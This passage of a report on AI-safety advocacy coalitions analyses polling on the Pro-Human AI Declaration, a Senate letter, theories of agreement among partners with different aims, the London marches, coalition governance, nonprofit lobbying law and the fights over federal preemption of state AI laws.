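Respondents then said whether they agreed with each principle on its own, and agreement ranged from 66% to 85%. Finally, they saw principles two at a time and picked the one they supported more. Hardin's release mixes these two measures. It calls human control the most popular principle and the protection of children the second, which is their order in the paired choices. But the figures it quotes for them, 83% and 77%, are their agreement rates, and several other principles had higher agreement than the one on children.

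| Principle | Agree | Chosen over another principle |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity must remain in control of AI | 83% | 70% |
| No exploiting children through emotional attachment | 77% | 69% |
| No AI that copies itself, improves itself, resists shutdown or controls weapons of mass destruction | 76% | 61% |
| An off-switch for powerful AI | 83% | 60% |
| AI should not replace family, friendship, faith and local ties | 72% | 43% |
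| No superintelligence without scientific consensus and public support | 69% | 43% |
| No AI monopolies | 69% | 33% |
| Democratic support for decisions about AI's role in work and society | 66% | 30% |

The head-to-head results are more useful for drafting because respondents had to choose between principles. The ban on superintelligence came 26th out of 33. Only 9% of respondents disagreed with it, but 24% were unsure. The principle against AI that copies itself, improves itself or resists shutdown came sixth, although it expresses much the same fear. Describing what a dangerous system would do seems to persuade more people than the word "superintelligence" does. The principles on monopolies, shared prosperity and democratic decisions also finished near the bottom, which is a problem for campaigners on economic power.

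Small differences in agreement mean little. The questionnaire accidentally included the principle on capability honesty twice, in almost identical words. Agreement fell from 83% the first time to 76% the second, 26 questions later, and strong disagreement rose from 1% to 8%. Respondents may have grown tired or irritated, so a principle near the end of the list may look less popular than it is.

The sponsor also worded the principles so that they were easy to agree with, and respondents did not have to weigh them against drawbacks such as higher prices or slower medical research. Of those polled, 73% of Trump voters and 89% of Harris voters chose the broad statement about human control. The poll is better evidence that voters of both parties share these sympathies than that they would support any particular bill.

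### Superintelligence among children, work and family

The demand about superintelligence is the third of the 33 principles and uses nearly the same words as the October Statement. The principles near it are demands for an off-switch and independent oversight, and the later parts cover monopolies, children, family ties, privacy and legal liability. This is a good exchange for PauseAI, because it endorses many things it has no reason to oppose, and in return a teachers' union and an evangelical body sign a demand for a conditional ban on superintelligence.

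Including the ban among many other principles makes it easy to ignore. A legislator could act on twenty of the principles and truthfully claim to support most of the Declaration without restricting frontier development. Ekō's sign-up page reduces the Declaration to its five headings, none of which includes the word "superintelligence". Someone who signs there to keep humans in charge may not know about the ban.

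The Declaration covers work less than its list of unions would suggest. The preamble mentions lost jobs, and two principles touch on shared prosperity and democratic decisions about work, but no principle mentions collective bargaining or dismissal. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is separate from the union federation, signed with a supplementary statement. In it, the Institute supports the "spirit" of the principles and adds that work is essential to human dignity and "must be central to any policy debate around AI". It also lists eight policies of its own, including stronger bargaining rights and a role for workers in research and development.

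Project Liberty Institute, which works on technology and democracy, also attached a note. The institute strongly supports the general vision but says the provisions on liability and on competition between AI companies will need elaboration. Notes like these let an organisation join without pretending to agree with everything, and they show its partners what they will have to argue about next. But if every signatory added one, a legislator couldn't tell what the coalition had agreed on.

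The event page also includes a sentence in which the signatories agree only with the spirit of the principles. The published text omits that sentence, so an organisation that signs without a note now seems to accept all 33 principles in full. Its leaders may still think they endorsed only a general direction. The AI groups would be unwise to assume that a union that signed in March will testify for a ban on superintelligence in October.

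### The letter to the Senate

On 16 September 2026, while the Senate was working on a federal framework for AI, twenty organisations and five individuals wrote to its Republican and Democratic leaders, John Thune and Chuck Schumer. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an AI policy group that signed the letter, published it. The signatories asked for enforceable government safety standards, mandatory independent evaluation of advanced models, and minimum federal rules that states can exceed.

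The letter describes "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". Eight of the signatories work mainly on AI, including the Future of Life Institute, Encode and the political arm of the Center for AI Safety. But Consumer Reports, known for testing products, and Common Sense Media, known for advising parents about media, also signed. So did Common Cause and Issue One, which campaign on democracy and the influence of money in politics, and the Institute for Family Studies, which is conservative.

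Several things in the letter make such a sentence easier for a consumer group to sign. Because the letter says "plausibly", the group has to accept only that extinction is possible, not that it is likely. The evidence is recent: the letter cites the summer's incidents and the accounts of whistleblowers, one of whom, Jacob Coxon, had resigned eight days earlier. Most of the argument is about product safety. The signatories say that technology companies should not write the safety rules for their own products, and consumer groups have said the same about cars and medicines for decades. The requests would be worth having even if there were no existential risk.

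The letter's signatories say that whistleblower protection and further rules on children's chatbots deserve attention, but they do not make either a condition. They do not ask for a pause or a ban on superintelligence. No union or religious body signed, and neither did PauseAI or ControlAI. It is unclear whether these organisations declined or were never invited, but the letter does not address jobs, which would matter to a union, or stopping development, which would matter to PauseAI.

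The list is still diverse by the measure that the California study used. It can be sorted into eight AI groups, three consumer groups, three groups for children, young people or families, three democracy groups, and three others, each of a different type. That gives a diversity score of 0.765, whereas the eight AI groups alone would score 0. By April, half of the twenty had already signed the Declaration, either directly or through a sister organisation. This overlap is consistent with Weingarten's remark to Nguyen that pressure on a government begins "with a statement of principles", but the summer's incidents might have brought the same groups together anyway.

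### Agreement without a shared theory

Ben Cumming, who runs the Future of Life Institute's communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were "fighting for the same thing". Two ideas, one from law and one from an AI safety researcher, help test claims like this.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein uses the term "incompletely theorised agreement" for cases in which people agree on an answer without agreeing on the theory behind it. Sunstein (1994), *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, gives the example of a law protecting endangered species. Some supporters of such a law may think we owe it to nature, others may want stable ecosystems, and others may hope an obscure plant will yield a medicine. Similarly, people may want the law to protect unions because unions are democratic, because they keep industrial peace or because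 they defend basic rights.

Sunstein distinguishes three levels at which such agreements occur:

- **An abstract principle.** People agree that murder is wrong but disagree about abortion.
- **A mid-level principle.** People agree that government may not discriminate by race, without agreeing on a theory of equality or on whether affirmative action is allowed.
- **A particular outcome.** People agree on who should win a case, or on a rule such as a speed limit of 60 miles per hour, and on a modest reason for it.

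Sunstein (1995), *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, focuses mainly on agreement about outcomes, because judges who will never share a philosophy still have to decide cases together. He advises staying at the lowest level of abstraction that will settle the matter, and says that people who disagree about an abstraction can move to something more particular. A union and a church that cannot agree on what human dignity requires might still both want a label on AI-generated video.

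In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law*, Sunstein (2007) argues that abstract agreements make it possible to write constitutions in divided societies, while agreements on specific practices make it possible to live under them. But somebody else has to fill in an abstract agreement later. When legislators require regulation to be "feasible" or "reasonable", an agency decides what that means. Whoever drafted a law based on the Declaration would likewise have to decide what its principles mean, and might well consult the companies that the organisers kept out of New Orleans.

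Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied the idea to the split between researchers who worry about present AI and those who worry about advanced AI. They think such agreements make sense when the underlying dispute will not end soon and a practical problem cannot wait. Their candidates include rules on military AI, AI-driven disinformation and publishing research that others could misuse. For example, a society's ability to tell truth from falsehood is worth protecting whether the threat comes from today's propaganda or from a future system that manipulates whole populations.

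They also warn that partners who never discussed their differences do not know where their agreement ends, so it may break suddenly when the technology changes. An early deal on one policy can also cut short a conversation that would have led both sides to a better policy. The worst result, in their view, is an agreement on vague values such as "responsible AI development", because it hides the disagreement without producing any policy. They recommend tying the agreement to something specific, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

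The Senate letter comes closest to this standard. A consumer advocate and someone who fears extinction can both say what a compulsory independent audit is, even though they want it for different reasons. The Declaration's demands for labels on AI-generated content, no legal personhood for AI and criminal penalties for executives are fairly specific, but a legislator could not do much with its principle that AI should create "authentic value". The Statement is clear about what should stop, but vague about when it could resume.

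### Agreement on a word

People can unite around a word without noticing that they understand it differently. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, calls this a conflationary alliance in *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term* (2023). He based the idea on about thirty conversations in which he had pressed people to explain what they meant by "consciousness". He remembered seventeen different answers, including introspection, being awake, and the experience of pleasure and pain. More than 80% of the people he told about the other answers seemed surprised. Yet almost all of them valued consciousness, so they could agree that conscious beings deserve protection.

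Critch argues that confusion over the word's meaning makes such an alliance grow, because each additional meaning brings in the people who care about it. The members then have a reason to avoid defining the word, since a definition would split them into smaller groups. Nobody needs to plan this, because alliances that avoid definitions tend to last longer.

Critch's evidence is thin. He reported the conversations from memory, years later, and took few notes. One reader replied that many of the seventeen meanings are compatible, and another thought the post had not really shown that an alliance around the word exists. People may also leave a word loose because they are still working out what it refers to. Still, the idea gives coalition builders a useful question, which is whether they have agreed to do anything at all. Sunstein's idea does not raise this question, because the people in his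 examples know what they have agreed to do and differ about why.

"Pro-human" may mean different things to different groups. The Future of Life Institute uses it to describe a future in which people keep control of machines. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, quoted in Hardin's launch release, wants to protect the human person and the family from a "transhumanist project". The AFL-CIO Tech Institute focuses on work. In its appeal to members for *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, Ekō attacks billionaires who treat the world "as a laboratory", and mentions surveillance, energy bills and healthcare costs.

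These meanings sometimes lead to the same answer. A chatbot that encourages a lonely child to depend on it harms the family and the child, and makes money for a billionaire. A system that nobody can switch off is a threat under every one of these meanings. On these questions the signatories agree on an outcome for different reasons, as Sunstein's judges do.

Other cases divide the groups. Suppose an insurance company replaces half its staff with software that is safe, honest and fully under its managers' control. This satisfies the principle on control, but the union would be unlikely to call the result pro-human. Or suppose an adult who lives alone wants an AI companion. A family group may think the companion replaces real relationships, while a civil liberties group may think the choice belongs to the adult. The Declaration contains a principle that supports each side but no rule for choosing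 between them.

"Humanity must remain in control" has the same problem, because it does not specify which humans. A superintelligence that obeyed one company's chief executive would be under human control, but Ekō's members would be appalled by it. The Declaration's section on concentrated power limits this ambiguity and gives them grounds to object, but people who read only the heading that came first in the poll will miss it.

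The case of Humans First suggests that a shared word is not enough to hold an organisation together. The group signed the Declaration and brought supporters of Donald Trump and progressive organisers together in a New York church hall in March 2026. According to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, it rebranded exactly a month later as a group of "grassroots conservatives" in favour of an America First AI policy. Signing a text together is much easier than deciding week after week what it means, which the standing Pro-Human AI Coalition now also has to do.

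In *Conflationary Alliances*, Critch writes that he tries to build such alliances only where he is willing to acknowledge openly that people may mean different things by the same word. A coalition could acknowledge this in a sentence of its preamble, or in a covering note where each partner explains what it means by "pro-human". It would probably lose a few signatures, but it would protect its partners from a hostile journalist who asked each of them for a definition.

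### A short minimum or a long list

A coalition can ask for the few things that every member wants, or for everything that no member opposes. The Senate letter takes the first approach and the Declaration the second. A long list gives each organisation something to show its own members, which matters when a union's officers have to explain why they are working with people who talk about extinction. But it also gives organisations that might join more to object to. If each of 33 principles had an independent 1% chance of putting off a given organisation, there would be a 28% chance (1 − 0.99³³) that at least one did, compared with 3% for three requests.

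In practice the risk of losing a signatory is lower, because the objections are not independent and an organisation may overlook a principle it dislikes if it cares enough about another. Reservations like the AFL-CIO Tech Institute's reduce the risk further. But the calculation shows why lists tend towards principles that nobody could dislike, such as trustworthiness. Adding many of these harmless principles makes it harder for a reader to find the demands that would burden a company.

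A short minimum demand will leave out some group's main concern. PauseAI gains less from the Senate letter than Consumer Reports does, because its demands would allow development to continue under supervision. A focused group has to decide whether the minimum is a step towards what it wants or a substitute for it. Compulsory audits look like a step, since a government that can inspect a model can find a reason to stop it, while a voluntary transparency pledge looks more like a substitute.

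A coalition also has to choose between principles and bill text. Principles are quicker to agree on and do not become outdated when a bill changes. Writing bill text forces partners to find out whether they agree. To turn the ban on superintelligence into law, they would have to define a system that does not exist yet, probably by the computing power used in training or by test results. They would also have to say who declares a scientific consensus and whether "strong public buy-in" means a poll, a vote in Congress or a referendum, and Russell and Tegmark might disagree on the answers.

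The Declaration reads most like a statute where it deals with liability, which helps explain why Project Liberty Institute raised its doubts there. Developers would be liable for defects, for misrepresenting what their systems can do and for poor safety controls, and time limits on lawsuits would allow for harms that emerge slowly. A company's lawyer can see at once what these terms would change. In AI Now Institute's *Why the AI Moratorium's Defeat May Signal a New Political Era*, Amba Kak described the general difficulty when reflecting on the coalition that fought federal preemption of state AI laws: "It's easy for all of us to agree on what we don't want."

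### When a legislator offers only part

Legislators rarely accept every part of a demand. Suppose a senator offers to require safety tests for children's chatbots and labels on AI-generated content, but nothing on frontier models. A parents' group that signed the Declaration has good reason to accept, because the offer gives its members what they want. The AI groups cannot accuse it of breaking an agreement, because the Declaration does not rank its principles and its signatories never promised to reject offers that left out one another's priorities.

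The Statement is harder to divide because a partial prohibition makes little sense. This protects it from being bargained away piece by piece, but it also leaves its supporters with no agreed response when a legislator offers a useful but weaker measure, such as a duty to report dangerous capabilities.

The letter's signatories call their requests a "minimum threshold" and tell Congress not to eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards. If a senator proposes that trade to Consumer Reports alone, the group has already publicly refused it. However, the signatories do not say what they will do if a bill meets two of the three requests. One organisation could endorse such a bill as progress while another opposed it as inadequate, and both could cite the letter.

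Partners can reduce this danger with a private agreement alongside the public text. For each main request, every organisation would state whether it could support a bill that left the request out, would stay silent, or would oppose the bill. If the union would oppose any bill that overrides state laws on hiring software, the AI group should know that before it meets a senator who wants to override those laws in exchange for requiring audits. The partners could also promise to give each other a few days' notice before endorsing a partial offer, which would limit their independence less than giving each other a veto.

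It would help to test the agreement on examples before anyone signs. The partners could each mark up the same three imaginary bills: one that protects children but ignores frontier models, one that requires audits but overrides state law, and one that pauses the largest training runs but does nothing for workers. If their markups mostly match, the shared demand probably means the same thing to all of them. If not, they can narrow the text to what they agree on, or sign the broad version knowing which kinds of bills will divide them.

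## Running a coalition: decisions, public identity and money

Partners who have agreed on a demand still have to settle who else may join, who talks to the press, how to make later decisions, who pays and how a member can leave. The longer they plan to work together, the more of this they need to write down. Partners in an ad hoc coalition, which Levi and Murphy call an event coalition, can settle most questions in a meeting or two. A standing coalition, close to what Levi and Murphy call an enduring one, needs firmer rules because each member has to trust that the others will still be contributing a year later.

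### The rules partners need

An open invitation brings in members quickly, but any of them can embarrass the rest. Before launching, the partners should decide whether to admit AI companies, groups that take money from them, and political parties. They should also decide who approves applications. If every member can veto a newcomer, one organisation can keep out a rival for reasons unrelated to AI.

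Coalitions usually take decisions in one of three ways, and each carries a different danger for a small group.

| Rule | How it works | Danger for a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | The coalition acts only if no member objects | One larger member can block the group's main request |
| Majority vote | The majority's decision binds everyone | Others can outvote the group and still use its name |
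| Opt-in | Each action carries only the names of members who choose it | Partners can ignore whatever the group proposes |

Suppose a coalition has three AI safety groups and seven unions, churches and parents' groups. Under majority voting, the other seven can outvote the AI groups whenever they agree. Weighting votes by membership would weaken the AI groups further, since one large union has more members than all the AI groups combined.

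Opt-in is the easiest rule for organisations that distrust each other. The People's AI Action Plan works roughly this way. Its members endorse a broad aim and then run their own campaigns. Partners can also mix the rules, for example by voting on routine matters such as meeting dates, requiring consensus to change the shared demand, and letting each member opt in to letters and protests.

A coalition may also have to respond faster than its members can decide. A senator's staff may want an answer on an amendment by the evening, while a union's executive committee meets once a month. The members can authorise two or three people to answer on their behalf within limits everyone has approved beforehand. Outside those limits, these spokespeople should speak only for their own organisations.

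Rules for leaving matter most after the partners have quarrelled, so it is better to agree on them beforehand. A departing member wants its name off the website at once, and the others want some notice before it criticises them in public. Both sides also need to know who keeps the coalition's name, its mailing list and any money left over.

### Who does the work

Free riding means enjoying the results of other people's work without contributing to it. The economist Mancur Olson set out the problem in 1965. For example, twenty organisations in a coalition might each value a law requiring audits of AI models at $50,000. If a week of one lobbyist's time costs $1,000 and raises the law's chance of passing by one percentage point, that week is worth $10,000 to the coalition but only $500 to the organisation that pays for it. Each organisation would do better to let another pay, and if they all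 reason this way, nobody lobbies.

An organisation that cares much more about the result may put in the week anyway. If an AI safety group values the same law at $200,000, the week is worth $2,000 to it, and it gains even if the other nineteen do nothing. A focused group should therefore expect to do a large share of the work in a mixed coalition. It may decide that having a union's name on the letter is worth the work, provided it has budgeted for it.

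Real coalitions have a few busy members and many quiet ones. Heaney and Leifeld (2017), in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions*, studied 171 prominent American interest groups and 74 health policy coalitions they belonged to. They asked a representative of each coalition which members led it, through either a formal position or informal work. The average coalition included about 14 of the 171 groups, and fewer than four of those were leaders. Founding members filled 102 of the 271 leadership roles, so a group that wants influence has good reason to join at the start.

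The proportion of members who led varied widely. Eight of the 12 members led in a coalition of business groups and insurers on health benefits, but only 5% did in a coalition against sexually transmitted diseases. The other members may still have been useful, since some organisations pay dues, give technical advice or just let the coalition print their names.

Members were more likely to lead when the coalition included groups close to both main parties. To measure groups' party leanings, Heaney and Leifeld asked 95 congressional staff which groups they dealt with regularly and found reliable, then compared the answers of Republicans and Democrats. The spread of leanings within a coalition averaged 4.3 points, and each additional point went with about 30% higher odds that a given member would lead. For a member with a 25% chance of leading, that means a chance of about 30%. A mixture of old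 and new groups, or of rich and poor ones, made no reliable difference.

Heaney and Leifeld suggest that groups put more effort into bipartisan coalitions because they expect these coalitions to succeed. This gives AI campaigners a reason to recruit from both left and right, even though bipartisan coalitions had no extra influence on federal agencies in Dwidar's study. But greater effort could also be what makes a coalition bipartisan, since energetic leaders may be better at recruiting from both parties.

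Groups that shared more memberships in other coalitions with their partners were also more likely to lead. A typical increase in shared memberships (one standard deviation) went with about 50% higher odds of leading, which would raise a 25% chance to about 33%. This result is less certain, because it disappeared in a simpler model that ignored how many coalitions each group had joined. That number may matter because groups in many coalitions could have less time for each one.

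Coalitions with a steering committee did not reliably have a greater share of leaders, and charging dues made a difference in only one of the four main models. These findings rest on one informant per coalition and on American health policy in 2003 and 2004. A varied membership may also make each group's work easier to notice without increasing it. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a committee and dues will make members do the work. A coalition can instead reserve benefits for members who contribute, such as a seat at a meeting with a minister.

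### The London march

On 28 February 2026, PauseAI UK and a new group, Pull the Plug, led a march past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that Frieda Lurken, who helped found the climate group Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, started Pull the Plug at the end of 2025. The group concentrates on present harms. It wants the British government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI, in which ordinary people hear from experts before making decisions, and to carry out those decisions.

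The two groups shared a date, route and platform but made different demands. PauseAI wanted the head of every AI company to support a pause in principle, which it defined on its sign-up page as agreeing to pause if every other developer stopped at the same time and independent auditors monitored companies and countries. Pull the Plug wanted binding assemblies. PauseAI UK kept its sign-up page and branding separate so that its message would stay on future AI. This also addressed the concerns of supporters who were uneasy about marching with a group focused on present harms. PauseAI UK reported that the two groups turned out in equal numbers.

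Maxime Fournes, PauseAI's chief executive, told the crowd outside Google DeepMind that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down". Many marchers had, but Pull the Plug was asking for a citizens' assembly with binding powers, which might vote for a pause or might decide that Britain should build data centres faster. The groups kept separate demands, so they could march together without resolving this difference.

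They did give people somewhere to talk about their differences after the march, at an assembly in a church with free food, where participants discussed their fears in small groups. One musician who spoke to Transformer wanted a licensing scheme that would permit only legitimate uses of AI. Others worried about water, picture books or extinction.

The partners described the day differently. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest ever AI safety protest and listed Assemble, which promotes citizens' assemblies, as the third member of the coalition. An Extinction Rebellion volunteer, writing in *MARCH AGAINST THE MACHINES* (Extinction Rebellion UK, 2026), called it the biggest protest about the *use* of AI and named Mad Youth Organise as the third partner. The volunteer reported "thousands" of marchers, PauseAI counted just over 300, and Pull the Plug gave a figure of 500 for the whole day, including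 the assembly. A hostile journalist could use these differences to discredit all the partners, so they should agree on a crowd figure before anyone publishes one.

Press coverage merged the separate demands. MLex's *Back stronger AI safeguards and 'democratic control,' campaigners urge UK govt* (2026), a summary for people who follow regulation, attributed the calls for both the assemblies and the global pause to one "coalition of campaign groups". Real Media reduced the two demands to a call for regulation. Separate sign-up pages let each group keep its own supporters' details, but the groups still can't control how outsiders describe their alliance.

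After February the two groups seem to have organised their main protests separately. In September, PauseAI UK demonstrated outside Downing Street. *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI* (Foot, 2026) reports that tens of thousands of people had just joined the group's campaign, after news that AI agents had hacked companies and warnings of a one-in-ten chance that humanity would die out by the end of the decade. *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that PauseAI drew about 1,000 people to a rally on 21 November. On 5 December, Pull the Plug and Extinction Rebellion led hundreds of people from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street.

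The December march was much closer to environmental and left-wing campaigning. *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Royle, 2026) describes 35 people who came by coach from north Devon, where they are fighting a proposed data centre. Pull the Plug invited "any and all organisations and individuals concerned about the impacts of AI", so PauseAI's members were free to come. But Pull the Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* offered places in climate, anti-racist, LGBTQ+, trade union and student blocs, with only "other" for someone worried about extinction.

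Pull the Plug also reused the name "March Against the Machines". In February, PauseAI's own sign-up page had advertised the joint event under that name, but by December it belonged in practice to Pull the Plug alone. Anyone who remembered the first march could easily have assumed that PauseAI was behind the second.

Neither group had promised more than a day of cooperation, so none of this makes the February alliance a failure. It brought PauseAI a far larger crowd than the few dozen at its protest the previous summer. The turnout of 1,000 in November suggests that PauseAI could later do better without Pull the Plug, but the news in September probably explains more of that growth than any choice of partner. PauseAI UK has since begun assembling organisations behind a proposed AI liability bill. That would be a harder test of cooperation than a march, because the partners would have to agree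 on a text.

### A coalition with staff

The Pro-Human AI Coalition has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and executive director, Lara Galinsky, are two of its five co-founders. The others are Frank McCourt, the businessman who founded Project Liberty; Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and Max Henderson, a co-founder of Ergo Impact. The coalition shares its slogan with the Pro-Human AI Declaration, but signing the Declaration is a much smaller commitment than joining a permanent body.

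Its work falls into five streams:

- coordinating policy work at state, federal and international level
- designing an architecture for AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"
- helping countries other than the United States and China to work out a common strategy
- developing campaigns around messages that move people to act
- creating demand and incentives for better AI products

Unlike the London marchers, a permanent staff can follow a bill for months and answer a senator the same day, but it also moves decisions away from ordinary members. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, Ergo Impact, the Canadian AI research institute Mila, and Omidyar, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder. Three of the five are the co-founders' organisations, and none is a union, a church or a parents' group. Such a committee should agree easily, but a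 teachers' union might reasonably ask why people who fund and study technology are steering a coalition that speaks for humanity.

The streams could also cause trouble for a group such as PauseAI. It wants AI development to stop, so it would be odd for it to help design open AI systems and stimulate demand for them. It would need the right to join only the policy stream, and to say publicly that it had done so.

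Several of the people and organisations in charge are wealthy. Omidyar and the Future of Life Institute both give grants, and McCourt has committed hundreds of millions of dollars to Project Liberty. A prospective member should ask which of them pay for the coalition's staff, and how much of the budget each provides. Results are harder to ask about because the five streams have no named bill, target or deadline, which leaves the membership as the most visible achievement so far.

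### What the law allows

American non-profits fall into different tax categories, named after sections of the tax code, and partners in the same coalition often have to follow different rules.

| | 501(c)(3) | 501(c)(4) |
|---|---|---|
| Typical examples | Charities, research institutes, churches | Advocacy groups, charities' political arms |
| Gifts | Donors can deduct them from taxable income | Not deductible as charitable gifts |
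| Lobbying | Limited | Unlimited if it serves the organisation's purpose |
| Supporting candidates | Forbidden | Allowed if it is not the main activity |

A 501(c)(3) organisation may lobby as long as this is not a "substantial part" of its activities, which is a vague standard. Most, though not churches, can instead choose a clearer test based on spending. They can then spend 20% of the first $500,000 of their charitable budget on lobbying, 15% of the next $500,000 and smaller shares after that, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $600,000 could spend $115,000. No more than a quarter of that, $28,750, could go on grassroots lobbying, which means urging the public to contact legislators about a particular bill.

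Unpaid volunteers' time does not count towards this limit, which helps citizen groups. A charity's share of a coalition lobbyist's salary does count. Money spent for or against a ballot measure also counts, because the voters are acting as legislators. A charity that joins a local campaign to restrict data centres needs to keep records of what it spends.

Elections are riskier because charities can lose their tax-exempt status if a coalition endorses a Senate candidate in the name of all its members. This is one reason organisations such as the Center for AI Safety have a separate political arm. A mixed coalition can leave endorsements to its 501(c)(4) members, which must use their own names and money.

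In Britain, a charity may campaign to change the law if this supports its charitable purpose, but it may not support a political party. Separate rules cover any group that spends money on campaigning that people could reasonably see as an attempt to influence their vote. These rules apply mainly in the year before a general election. For the 2024 election, a group had to register with the Electoral Commission before spending more than £10,000 across the United Kingdom on such campaigning.

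Joint campaigning makes that threshold easier to cross. If two groups spend money under a common plan, each normally has to count the combined total. If two partners each spent £6,000 on a joint election campaign, each would count £12,000 and have to register. A march to ask every party for AI regulation would usually fall outside these rules, but leaflets comparing the parties' records on AI might not. Partners should take legal advice before an election year begins.

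### Donors, subpoenas and hidden sponsors

Most small groups depend on very few sources of money. PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year to run. PauseAI's central body paid all of this until 2026, then agreed to continue only until the middle of that year, so the British group had to find its own donors. Pull the Plug's *About Us* mentions memberships, foundations and individual gifts. A mix like this gives a group some protection if one donor leaves. Partners planning a two-year campaign together need to know whether each has money for the second year.

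Dependence on a few donors also invites the charge that a group is a front. Industry critics have claimed that wealthy believers in effective altruism dictate what AI safety groups say, or that a company is using the groups to burden its competitors. A list of donors can't settle either charge, because a donor may support what the group already believed. Public opposition to something a funder wanted is better evidence that the group is independent.

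In 2025 OpenAI used a lawsuit to look for such links. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, was suing to stop it from becoming an ordinary for-profit company. OpenAI sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents) to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it, including Encode and Ekō. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said in October that a sheriff's deputy had brought a subpoena to his home. OpenAI was demanding his private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law Encode had supported.

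Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and that this raised fair questions about who was funding it. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode. The brief gave OpenAI some reason to ask about Musk, but it is much harder to see why OpenAI needed messages about a state safety law for a dispute over its own structure. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas did not look good.

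Even a subpoena that turns up nothing can take up a small organisation's time and leave it with legal fees. It can also cover a partner's emails, so coalition members should write to each other assuming that an opponent may read it. They should agree in advance whether the larger members will help a smaller one pay for a lawyer.

In 2026, child-safety groups reportedly joined a coalition without knowing that OpenAI was funding it. The problem was the lack of disclosure rather than working with the company. Common Sense Media had openly joined OpenAI in January to back a California ballot measure on children and AI, and in September it signed the letter asking the Senate for binding safety standards. Its members could judge both decisions. A group that learns of a sponsor from a reporter has had no chance to consult its members or explain its reasons to them, and its other allies may doubt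 how carefully it checks the coalitions it joins.

### Checks before joining

A small group can make most of these checks with a few emails and a search of public records:

- Ask who pays for the coalition's staff, website and events, and who pays those funders in turn. Ask for the answer in writing, with each donor's share of the budget and a promise to report new donors. If the organisers refuse, that is reason enough to stay out.
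- Find out who registered the coalition's website and who employs the person sending the invitations. A public relations firm may be working for a client it has not mentioned.
- Telephone two existing members, preferably of different types, and ask what they were told when they joined and what they have done since.
- Read the rules on decisions. If there are none, ask what happened the last time members disagreed.
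- Ask whether the coalition can use the group's name on a new statement without fresh permission.
- Estimate the work in hours per month. If the group would be one of the few active members, it should ask for a say in the strategy to match.
- Check the tax status of the main partners and whether the coalition plans to do anything in an election.
- Settle who keeps the supporters' details. In Britain, data protection law limits what partners can do with names that people gave to one organisation, so the sign-up form has to make clear which groups will contact them.
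- Write down how to leave, including how quickly the others must remove the group's name and whether they may go on using the name of any event the partners created together.

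## What coalitions have won and lost in fights over AI law

The largest AI coalitions in the United States formed to stop a law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill relied on preemption, a federal law's power to override state laws on the same subject. Congress had no general AI law to replace the state laws.

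### Preemption

That month, 141 organisations, including the Southern Poverty Law Center and a union of Google workers, wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. A bipartisan group of 40 attorneys general (the states' chief legal officers) also signed a letter opposing it, as did 260 state legislators from all 50 states in a separate letter. In late June, 17 Republican governors asked Congress to remove the clause.

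Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, then negotiated a compromise that would have shortened the moratorium to five years and spared some laws on children and artists. Her state had recently passed a law against copying musicians' voices. Child-safety advocates and conservative activists attacked the deal, and she abandoned it within about a day. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces a run of industry setbacks that began with this vote.

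The victory was less secure than the margin suggests. Two days earlier, a five-year moratorium had a fair chance of becoming law. Once Blackburn withdrew her support, senators who had favoured the moratorium gained nothing by defending it, and even Ted Cruz, its main Senate sponsor, voted to remove it.

The governors probably had more influence on that vote than any non-profit. The budget bill passed the Senate by a single vote, so Republican leaders could lose few of their own senators, and those senators had more reason to listen to Republican governors than to a mostly progressive group of organisations. The moratorium would also have taken some power away from governors, attorneys general and state legislators, so they might have fought it even if no coalition had existed.

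Non-profits still supplied much of the argument. Blackburn said she could not stop states from protecting their citizens until Congress had passed its own protections, such as the Kids Online Safety Act. Parents' groups had campaigned for that bill for years, and musicians had campaigned for Tennessee's law. The coalition also gave senators of both parties a respectable reason to vote the same way.

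Supporters of preemption tried again in November 2025, when House Republicans considered adding it to the annual defence bill. The progressive campaign group Demand Progress brought together more than 250 organisations to oppose the idea, including parents' groups, unions, artists, environmentalists and educators (Demand Progress, *250+ Orgs to Congress*, 2025). Attorneys general from both parties, 36 in all, signed a letter against it (NAAG, 2025), and more than 270 state lawmakers also objected (JURIST, *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation*, 2025). Congress passed the bill without preemption. But the bill needed votes from both parties, so Democrats could probably have kept preemption out even if far fewer groups and officials had objected.

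After failing twice in Congress, the administration turned to powers that did not need a vote. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement saying that federal rules implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, has argued at each step that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers its campaign.

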